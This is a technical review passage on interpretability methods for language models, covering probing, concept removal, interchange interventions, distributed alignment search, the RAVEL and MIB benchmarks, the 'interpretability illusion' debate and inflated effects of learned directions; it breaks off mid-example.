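Validation probes, like other probes, can respond to information the model doesn't use. If an edit changes only that information, the completeness score will be too high. The link between completeness and verb choice is reassuring, but our interpretation of it relies on already knowing that English verbs depend on their subjects. When a concept's role is unknown, an edit with a high completeness score and no effect on the output could mean that the model ignores the concept or that the probe and the model use different directions.

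The target for removal is also debatable. Canby and colleagues argue that a frozen model has never seen erased states, so it should not be expected to fall back on the usual frequency of each value. But a probe might do so if its training data were unbalanced. About 70 per cent of the test sentences have singular subjects. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 70 per cent for every erased state, even a perfect removal would score only 0.6 for completeness. This might lower removal's score a little, but it would not explain a score of 0.33.

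Selectivity covers only one non-target concept, so an edit could leave the number of "keys" intact and still damage many other properties that no probe checks. This helps reconcile these results with the BERT reruns. INLP looks fairly selective here, with a score of 0.78, but it ruined word prediction in the amnesic experiments. In BERT, it removed only eight directions to hide a two-valued concept, compared with hundreds for grammatical role. The study now spans five models but still uses only one grammatical task, with one target and one non-target concept.

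Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a very small Pythia model. They tested no removal method, so nobody has yet checked the removal results on a model of Llama 3's generation, but their results cast doubt on the advantage of nonlinear edits. On the same kind of agreement sentences, linear AlterRep reached a reliability of 0.77 in Llama, against 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD. In Pythia, however, AlterRep scored 0.49 and the other two scored 0.61 each. The ranking also varied between grammatical tasks within Llama. FGSM scored 0.96 against AlterRep's 0.68 on one task, but 0.10 against 0.77 on another. The best method seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers need to measure reliability again for each new model and task.

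Khorasani and colleagues also propose choosing the edit's direction without a probe. They move the hidden state in the direction that most increases the wanted verb's score relative to the original verb's. This edit reached 0.87 on the agreement sentences in Llama. It avoids the risk that a probe and the model use different directions, and it may suit people who only want to control the output. But its success doesn't show whether the model chooses verbs by the subject's number, because the researcher selected the edit for its effect on the verb.

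## Does swapping in values from another input isolate the effect better?

Removal leaves the model with a state in which the subject is neither singular nor plural, which hardly any real sentence produces. An interchange intervention instead supplies a value that the model computed on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how strongly a typical state expresses the plural or which constant is neutral. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses interchanges to avoid values that no input produces. Only whole-state patching fully achieves this, since a partial swap can still combine two real states into one that no sentence produces.

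### Choosing the base and the source

Whole-state patching copies the entire hidden state, so its effect can be attributed to one concept only if the base and source inputs differ in that concept alone. Linguists call two such phrases a minimal pair. For example, "the boy with the keys" and "the boys with the keys" differ only in the subject's number.

In the two-noun example, where y = 2C + D, a pair can differ in two concepts. The isolated effect of the subject's number is 4.

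| Base | Source | y before the swap | y after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy with the keys | the boys with the keys | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| the boy with the key | the boys with the keys | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| the boy with the keys | the boys with the key | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The second pair overstates the effect of the subject's number by half, and the third understates it by half. Averaging over random pairs from the 100 correlated sentences gives 5.2, the same wrong answer as the difference of class means.

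The choice of source also determines what the experiment tests. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), discusses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the source replaces one of the names with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

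Minimal pairs are enough for whole-state patching. To find the part of the state that encodes the subject's number, a researcher also needs pairs in which the nearby noun differs, and must say in advance what the model should do after each swap.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides these predictions. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, then change a step of the algorithm and the matching part of the network in the same way. If the two always give matching results, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

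An algorithm for the agreement example has one intermediate variable:

1. Set N to the number of the subject.
2. Output "open" if N is plural and "opens" if it is singular.

Suppose we match N with a subspace of BERT's hidden state at the missing word. If the algorithm describes BERT correctly, copying the values in this subspace from a source sentence will make BERT choose the verb that agrees with the source's subject, regardless of the other nouns in either sentence.

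Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, state the requirement in general form. Let L be the network and A the algorithm. An alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. A is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running A under ω(i)

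On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the algorithm. The two results must be the same.

The researcher already knows the translation for the inputs and outputs, and can derive the one for N from the data. If BERT's subspace takes some value on a sentence, τ maps that value to the value N has when the algorithm runs on the same sentence. This leaves τ undefined for values that no sentence produces. If two sentences give the same value in the subspace but different values of N in the algorithm, τ can't be defined this way, and the subspace can't correspond to N.

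### Distributed alignment search

Early work matched each variable with a group of neurons, meaning individual entries of the state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can miss a structure that is really there. The network determines whether two inputs p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden state has two entries,

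h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. An algorithm that stores p and q separately predicts that copying p from the source will change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". But the two entries are just p and q seen in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate the state back, copy the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

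Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. For the agreement example it works like this:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number k of coordinates to match with N.
2. Run the model on a base and a source sentence, and record their states h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R, which is random at the start.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, then rotate back. The result is h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), the subspace interchange defined earlier, where the columns of P are the first k rows of R.
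5. Put this state into the base run and let the model finish.
6. Ask the algorithm for the counterfactual label y*, the verb it outputs on the base sentence when N has the source's value.
7. Compute the loss, −log p(y*), and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce it. The model's own weights stay frozen.

After fitting R on many pairs, the researcher fixes it and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the model's answer is y*. These pairs should be new, since R may have overfitted the earlier ones. An algorithm with several variables gets several blocks of coordinates, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a further block for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. The researcher has to find k by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask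 that sets the size of each block.

Like the probe-free method of Khorasani and colleagues, DAS chooses an edit by its effect on the output. But DAS has to meet a stricter requirement, because the output must sometimes change and sometimes stay the same to match y*.

In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D both count as "true". An algorithm that first checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first layer. When the algorithm was matched to groups of neurons instead, the best score was 73 per cent. An algorithm that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. These scores are for the pairs used in training, so they show that a suitable rotation exists but are weaker evidence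 that it works on new inputs.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks that could not do the task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So a large enough search space can produce above-chance IIA even when the network cannot do the task, a problem that later critics of DAS have pursued.

### What a high IIA supports

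According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. Studies sample only a small number of input pairs, so their scores support only the claim that the network's answers usually agree with the algorithm's on similar pairs. An edit can produce this agreement without isolating the concept.

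In the two-noun example, suppose we draw the base and the source independently from the 100 sentences and use the algorithm in which the verb agrees with the subject. The table compares four swaps. The vectors u and v are the directions that encode the subject's and the nearby noun's number, and w holds the weights that turn the state into the output.

| Swap | Effect on y of a source that differs only in the subject (should be 4) | Effect on y of a source that differs only in the nearby noun (should be 0) | IIA |
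|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Along w | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Along u | 4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Perpendicular to v | 2.8 | 0 | 60% |

The only swap that leaves the nearby noun alone has the lowest score. IIA depends on which verb is more likely, and in this example the sign of y always follows the subject, so copying some of the nearby noun's influence does not lower the score. A score of 60 per cent is also only 10 points better than an edit that did nothing, which would score 50 per cent because half of the pairs have subjects of the same number. If all four combinations of nouns were equally common, the swap that scores 60 per cent here would score 75 per cent.

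Something similar happened in BERT when Geiger and colleagues, in their second experiment, returned to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found 256 dimensions in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100 per cent. Within that subspace, they found two parts that divided it almost perfectly, one for the identity of each word (IIA of 97 to 98 per cent). The subspace therefore held the two words, from which a later layer could work out the relation, rather than the relation it had seemed to encode. The equality network passed the same check, because its subspace for "the first pair is equal" did not contain the identity of the first object.

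### RAVEL

A direct test of selectivity needs swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL around such tests. It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method identifies one part of the state as encoding a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The share of successes on the first kind of test is the Cause score, the share on the second kind is the Iso score, and their average is the Disentangle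 score.

Plain DAS trains only on the first kind of test. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version whose loss also includes the second kind, averaged over all the other attributes. They tested every method on Llama 2 7B by swapping values at the entity's last token, and they report results from the best layer. They give separate scores for entities absent from training and for unfamiliar prompt templates.

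| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe, similar to RLACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned choice of single entries | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

For comparison, an edit that changed nothing would score about 50, because its Iso score would be near 100 and its Cause score near 0. Principal components and the sparse autoencoder score lower than that, and the best method scores only 10 to 16 points higher.

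When Huang and colleagues swapped the "continent" subspace found by plain DAS, the time zone also changed in 62 per cent of cases. Multi-task training, which uses pairs that penalise changes to other concepts, removed most of these side effects. Swapping therefore isolates a concept better after this kind of training, but it may still change concepts that no training pair tests.

This training did not separate some attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. The difficulty may come from the model rather than from the edits. If the model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country also changes the language, but the Iso score still counts that as an error. Separation also improved with depth, with the Iso score for "country" rising from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

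Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later set a new best result on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B. Their method, described in *HyperDAS*, trains a second network to choose both the token position and the subspace for each concept. They acknowledge that such a powerful method might inject new information into the model rather than only reveal what is there.

### The causal-variable track of MIB

MIB extends such tests to more tasks. In one of its tracks, researchers try to find the part of a hidden state that corresponds to a given variable of a given algorithm, and most of the results are scored by IIA. Mueller and colleagues fixed the base and source pairs in advance so that different variables predict different outputs.

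In the multiple-choice task, for example, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has its correct answer in fourth place, labelled D, and the source has its correct answer in second place, labelled Q. Swapping in the source's position variable should make the model answer B, the label of the base question's second option. Swapping in the answer variable should make it answer Q, so an edit that copies both variables can't pass both tests.

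The next table gives the IIA, as a percentage, for Llama 3.1 8B in the best layer. The middle three methods learn which features to swap, and differ in whether those features are the state's own entries, principal components or sparse autoencoder features.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Option position | Answer letter | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 | 100 | 65 |
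| Single entries | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 | 100 | 58 |
| Principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 | 74 | 99 | 56 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 | 99 | 55 |
| Whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 | 100 | 45 |

The first three columns use RAVEL's data on cities, with equal numbers of swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer. DAS leads or ties in every column. Averaged over layers, it also led for every variable and model that Mueller and colleagues tested, except on one arithmetic task where no method beat chance. DAS does better partly because it is the only method here that learns its features from the algorithm's predictions. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the hidden state's own entries.

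A perfect score on the answer letter can mean little. In some layer, the state at the chosen position already determines the letter, so copying the whole state also reaches 100 per cent. The option position is the more demanding test, and DAS beats whole-state patching on it by 23 points.

The methods' main failure is on the carried digit. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a 1 to the tens. If we swap in the carry value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method found more than faint signs of a carry variable in Llama, and none found any in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a nonlinear form that a rotation can't separate, and the low scores are consistent with either explanation.

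All these figures are baselines from 2025. MIB's public leaderboard is open to new methods, so the best results achievable by late 2026 were at least this good and may have been better.

### How an estimate depends on the interventions tested

An IIA is an average, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* argues that researchers should state which inputs and interventions it averages over. Its example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed explanation was a smaller network that kept the 256 most variable of the 512 hidden units. Each test swapped a random selection of those units between two images and compared the answers of the full and reduced networks. The two agreed in 99 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and in 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the explanation has no single fidelity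 score because the result depends on how likely each unit is to be swapped.

Once the researcher has fixed the distribution, standard statistics can bound the sampling error. With n independent tests, each scored between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 95 per cent could be 91. The bound assumes that the researcher chose n beforehand and looked once. Many stop when the result seems clear, which makes the interval too narrow. A "confidence sequence" stays valid however often they look, and the simplest version widens the margin in this example to 9.5 points. A more elaborate version takes advantage of low variance. On the digit network it needed 64 tests to establish agreement above 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for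 the simple one.

Trying many candidates and reporting the best also inflates the score, and RAVEL and MIB both report the best layer. For a model with 32 layers, the simplest correction divides δ by 32, which raises the margin for 1,000 tests per layer from 4.3 to 6.0 points. With a test set that large, the 23-point gap for the option position would still exceed the margin, but some of the smaller gaps between methods would not.

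With the paper's method, researchers can also look for failures without biasing the average, by testing suspicious interventions more often and giving each result proportionally less weight. But the paper is explicit that all this solves the problem of estimation, not identification. In the two-noun example, a million tests would only make us more certain that the swap along w has an IIA of 100 per cent.

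### Is this all that a computational explanation requires?

A researcher who has found a matching algorithm may need nothing further. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They start from the idea, familiar from Woodward, that to explain something is to say what would have happened had things been different, and so how one could control it. Suppose we can translate a network's activations into new coordinates without losing information, and then group these coordinates so that every intervention on the algorithm has a matching one in the network. We can then use the algorithm to predict correctly what the network would do under each of these matching interventions. We can also change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others as they were. For a single, precisely specified behaviour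 of a single system, they find it "hard to imagine how we could demand more".

On this account, a hidden state gets its meaning largely from its role. A subspace represents the subject's number if it carries information about that number, the model uses the information to choose the verb, and the subspace's state can be incorrect. The last condition is a problem for IIA. Suppose that in some sentences the plural noun "keys" puts the subspace into its "plural" state although the subject is "boy", and the model wrongly chooses "open" instead of "opens". We would like to say that the model misrepresents the subject as plural. But an algorithm whose variable stands for "subject plural, or misleading noun nearby" would match the network better, and under that algorithm the "plural" state is correct. To prefer the simpler algorithm, whose variable stands only for "subject plural", we need a reason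 other than its IIA score, such as its simplicity or its success in predicting new cases.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that matching is too weak in two respects. If any translation is allowed, however contrived, almost any network that solves a task implements almost any algorithm for it, so the significance of a match depends on which translations are allowed. DAS restricts them substantially by allowing only rotations. They also point out that researchers rarely care about one fixed set of inputs and want to know what the model will do on new ones. A subspace fitted to a narrow set of sentences may play its role only within that set.

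They therefore look for evidence in predictions about unfamiliar inputs. In one example, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. The currency is irrelevant to the comparison, so a model that has learned a general algorithm should handle Turkish lira as well as dollars. They cite Huang and co-workers (2025), who found that variables located by linear methods helped to predict when a model would answer such variants correctly. For the agreement example, the corresponding test would be to learn the subspace from phrases such as "the boy with the keys" and see whether swapping it also controls the verb in "the boy who lost the keys". The test would also check whether the swap fails in the same sentences where the model itself picks the wrong verb.

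## Can an edit succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use?

A swap can change the model's answer exactly as a proposed algorithm predicts and still work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. They focused mainly on DAS, which selects a direction by its effect on the output and so may select one that does not affect the model's ordinary behavior.

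### How two useless directions combine into an effective one

Swapping the state's component along one direction changes the output only if two conditions hold. The base and source states must differ along that direction, or there is nothing to copy. Later layers must also respond to it, or the copied value has no consequences. A direction that encodes the subject's number, and that the model uses to choose the verb, meets both conditions. But so can a mixture of two perpendicular directions, p and q, that meet one condition each:

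- p is causally disconnected. It varies with the concept, but no later computation reads it.
- q is dormant. Later layers would respond to a change in it, but it has the same value in both states.

Swapping along p alone or q alone does nothing. Now swap along d = (p + q)/√2, and write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the source and base states. The swap adds (d·Δ)d to the base state. Because q·Δ = 0, this equals

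½(p·Δ)p + ½(p·Δ)q

The first term has no effect on later layers, but the second does. The edit has therefore turned a difference along p, which the model does not use, into a change along q, which does not vary across ordinary inputs. If d mixes p and q unequally, so that d = p cos α + q sin α, the factor ½ in the second term becomes cos α sin α. This factor is largest at α = 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the biggest effect will favour an equal mixture.

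Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Swap | State afterwards | Output |
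|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap reproduces the full effect without changing the third unit, so anyone who looked only at outputs would conclude that (1, 1, 0)/√2 encodes the input as well as the third unit does.

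Transformer MLPs have many disconnected directions. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP turns 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and uses an output matrix to map the result back to 768. That matrix has rank at most 768, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the 3,072-dimensional space have no effect on anything that follows.

### The two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example about Mary and John. The model should complete the sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but had seemed to contribute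 almost nothing.

They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the hidden activations of that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Base and source sentences differed only in the order of the first two names. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were absent from training. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent the average log odds are zero, and above that they favour the wrong name.

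| What the swap copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part of that direction that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

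Copying the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part can't influence anything on its own. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under a similar test. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so for this test a direction counted as read if it affected what the three main name-copying heads attend to.

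A larger subspace did not help. Swapping 100 dimensions of the MLP reduced the preference by 62 per cent, but the reduction fell to 17 per cent when the read and unread parts were separated so that one could no longer affect the other. The search was also run on an MLP with random weights, with only the change caused by the swap added to the real layer's output. It found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

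The random-weights result supports their argument that the illusion should be common. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later component reads it. Every MLP in between receives the feature as input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, including along directions that its output matrix maps to zero. The output matrix can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later component reads. Both conditions hold regardless of what the MLP has learned.

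### Editing facts

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and co-workers found in 2023 that ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model, succeeds even in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. In GPT2-XL, the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention's score for producing the new fact, where 1 is complete success, fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that has nothing to do with the original fact. They do not consider this a flaw in the edit, since someone who edits a model wants to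 change it. But the edit's success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

They also used DAS to search for directions that would make the model answer one factual prompt with the answer to another. Editing along these directions often worked, but copying the whole MLP activation, or only the part that is read, had a negligible effect.

### Checks for a dormant pathway

The tests in these experiments can be applied to other learned directions:

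1. Split the direction into the part that later computation reads and the part it ignores, and swap along the read part alone. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion.
2. Compare how much ordinary inputs vary along each part. If they hardly vary along the read part, it is dormant.
3. Swap the whole component. If this does nothing, a large effect from one of its directions is suspicious.
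4. Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position must go through it. Their residual-stream direction did well on the fourth check. Only the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the signal had output along this direction that depended on the order of the names. The direction was also similar (cosine 0.78) to the one that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads from one name to the other.

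### The case against calling it an illusion

Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the label. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the test rules out good explanations as well as bad ones. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But the output reads the combination (0, 2, 1), which points in a slightly different direction, so (0, 0, 1) splits into a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the read part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect survives, so this genuine direction also counts as an illusion by the first check.

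They conclude from this that, in general, the directions along which a model's states vary across inputs need not be the directions that later layers read. A faithful representation will usually have a component that later layers ignore. On this view, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found reflect how a network distributes information over many units. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but would see well-supported examples as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

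The figure of 20 per cent comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Its length is only about 0.45, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling improves the result, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make it worse. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it adds 4 to the output, which is the full effect. The disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling, because its read part points the same way. Without rescaling it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the genuine direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, but the reason is that both pass after rescaling, not that the good one fails. With a single output, only one direction is read, and every candidate reduces to it. An MLP's output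 matrix reads up to 768 directions, so the check can be more informative there.

A deeper objection is that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. If we describe the three-unit network by the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, the first carries the signal, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. In these coordinates, the original third unit is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, so it now counts as the illusion. Wu and colleagues make a similar point by writing the network as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways and cancels one copy.

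Makelov and colleagues answer that the division of a transformer into parts is not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Making the MLP direction look genuine would require mixing activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which appear to have different functions. They concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces whose contributions cancel. They consider this unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and the cancellation would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

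### Was there an effect to explain?

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. In the disputed MLP activations, IIA was at most 4.2 per cent, although GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of the original sentences right. Their other work on DAS had found values of around 85 per cent. They regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, so they see no illusion to explain. A measure based on log odds can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap reduces this to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by half but the answer is the same.

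That example is extreme, since GPT-2's average preference for the right name was about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' reply contains evidence for this. No single attention head in layer 8 had an IIA above roughly zero for the position signal, not even the two heads known to be most responsible for it. A low IIA in one component therefore does not show that its effect is unimportant.

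Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and was tested on that pair. The direction could then match a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and many directions could probably do so. This weakens the evidence from the swaps between facts, but not the comparison with ROME, which did not use DAS.

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their language suggests, because both believe that the model's normal route bypasses this MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they found an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP's hidden activations. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

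### Whole-state patching as a reference

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a way to measure how much of a learned effect the model itself produces. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so they use its effect as the reference for any direction learned at the same place. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds this reference.

The reference effect, which comes from patching the whole state, depends on where one patches. Let T be the total effect of replacing the whole input. Patching the whole final state, from which the model computes its prediction, has an effect of exactly T. So does patching every position in a layer, provided the two inputs line up token by token. At a single position in an earlier layer, the effect is whatever passes through that position, and one has to measure it.

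It may seem impossible for part of a state to have a larger effect than the whole. To see why it isn't, suppose that the output responds linearly to small changes in the state, and let w be the direction in which it rises fastest. Then, to first order,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of one direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together change the output the opposite way. In the two-noun example, when only the nearby noun differed, swapping the whole state changed the output by 2, but swapping along u changed it by 2.4. Swapping along the direction perpendicular to u changed it by −0.4.

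Tanyel and Ayvaz give a simpler example in two dimensions. The concept changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates, so w = (1, 1):

| Swap | Change in state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the concept's direction, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

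The halfway direction has the largest effect but is a worse description of the concept. It changes the second coordinate, which does not vary with the concept, and the last swap undoes that change. If the output depended only on the second coordinate (w = (0, 1)), swapping the whole state would have no effect, while swapping along the halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, with (1, 0) as the disconnected direction and (0, 1) as the dormant one. A milder form of the same geometry, in which Δ and w are neither parallel nor perpendicular, can therefore inflate an effect.

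For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible first-order effect is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). When the angle θ between w and Δ is less than 90 degrees, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. The ratio is 1 when w and Δ point in the same direction, 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees.

### Why learned directions are inflated

The usual DAS loss, −log p(y*), reaches zero only when the model gives the target answer y* a probability of 1. Suppose the model gives "open" a probability of 70 per cent on the source sentence. Patching the whole state at the end of the network reproduces the 70 per cent, but DAS can lower the loss further if it finds a direction that raises the probability to 99 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an objective effect-seeking. Fitting a probe or a difference of means does not use the effect of the swap, so it does not favour directions with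 larger effects.

They tested this on 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym and RAVEL. For each task in each model, they trained one direction in the final state, where the reference is exactly T. After exclusions, 1,168 combinations of model and task remained. In 1,124 of them, a direct search showed that a single direction could exceed T, and DAS exceeded T in 1,096. The median effect of DAS ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

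Most of the 28 exceptions fit the explanation. All but one came from sentences about words such as "ever", which normally need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence. The models already gave "ever" almost no probability in the base sentence, so reducing it further would have lowered the loss very little.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, keeping the same initial directions. With a squared error that penalised any departure from each pair's total effect, T, the learned effect ended a median of 3.0 per cent from T. This is strong evidence that the original objective produced most of the excess. It does not show that the new direction is the right one, because the size of the effect is no longer an independent test when training aims for T.

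A confounder could also explain the excess. If a second feature changed along with the target and pushed the output the other way, patching the whole state would include that opposing push, and patching a direction without it would have a larger effect. This could happen in CausalGym's agreement tasks because they change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz re-paired the sentences so that only the number changed, as in "senators" and "senator". Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.20 and 2.14 times T, almost the same as the 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs, and the DAS effect exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The test rules out the choice of noun as the explanation, but it can't separate grammatical number from other features of plural words.

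Testing on new examples does not remove the excess either. With new templates for the two-name task, DAS exceeded T in all 13 testable models. A held-out test detects directions that work only for particular names or sentences, but an inflated direction may overshoot on every new sentence in the same way. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, mainly because no single direction could then exceed T.

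### Inflated effects inside the network

Researchers look in earlier layers for the place where a model uses a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 78 tasks in six models with up to about a billion parameters, covering every word or phrase of the sentence at every second layer. The difference between base and source reached 18,221 of these places. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Results were similar in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but these were tested on only three tasks.

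In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source has negative words in place of "sweet" and "cherished", and the output is the log odds of "terrible" against "great". All effects in the table are multiples of T.

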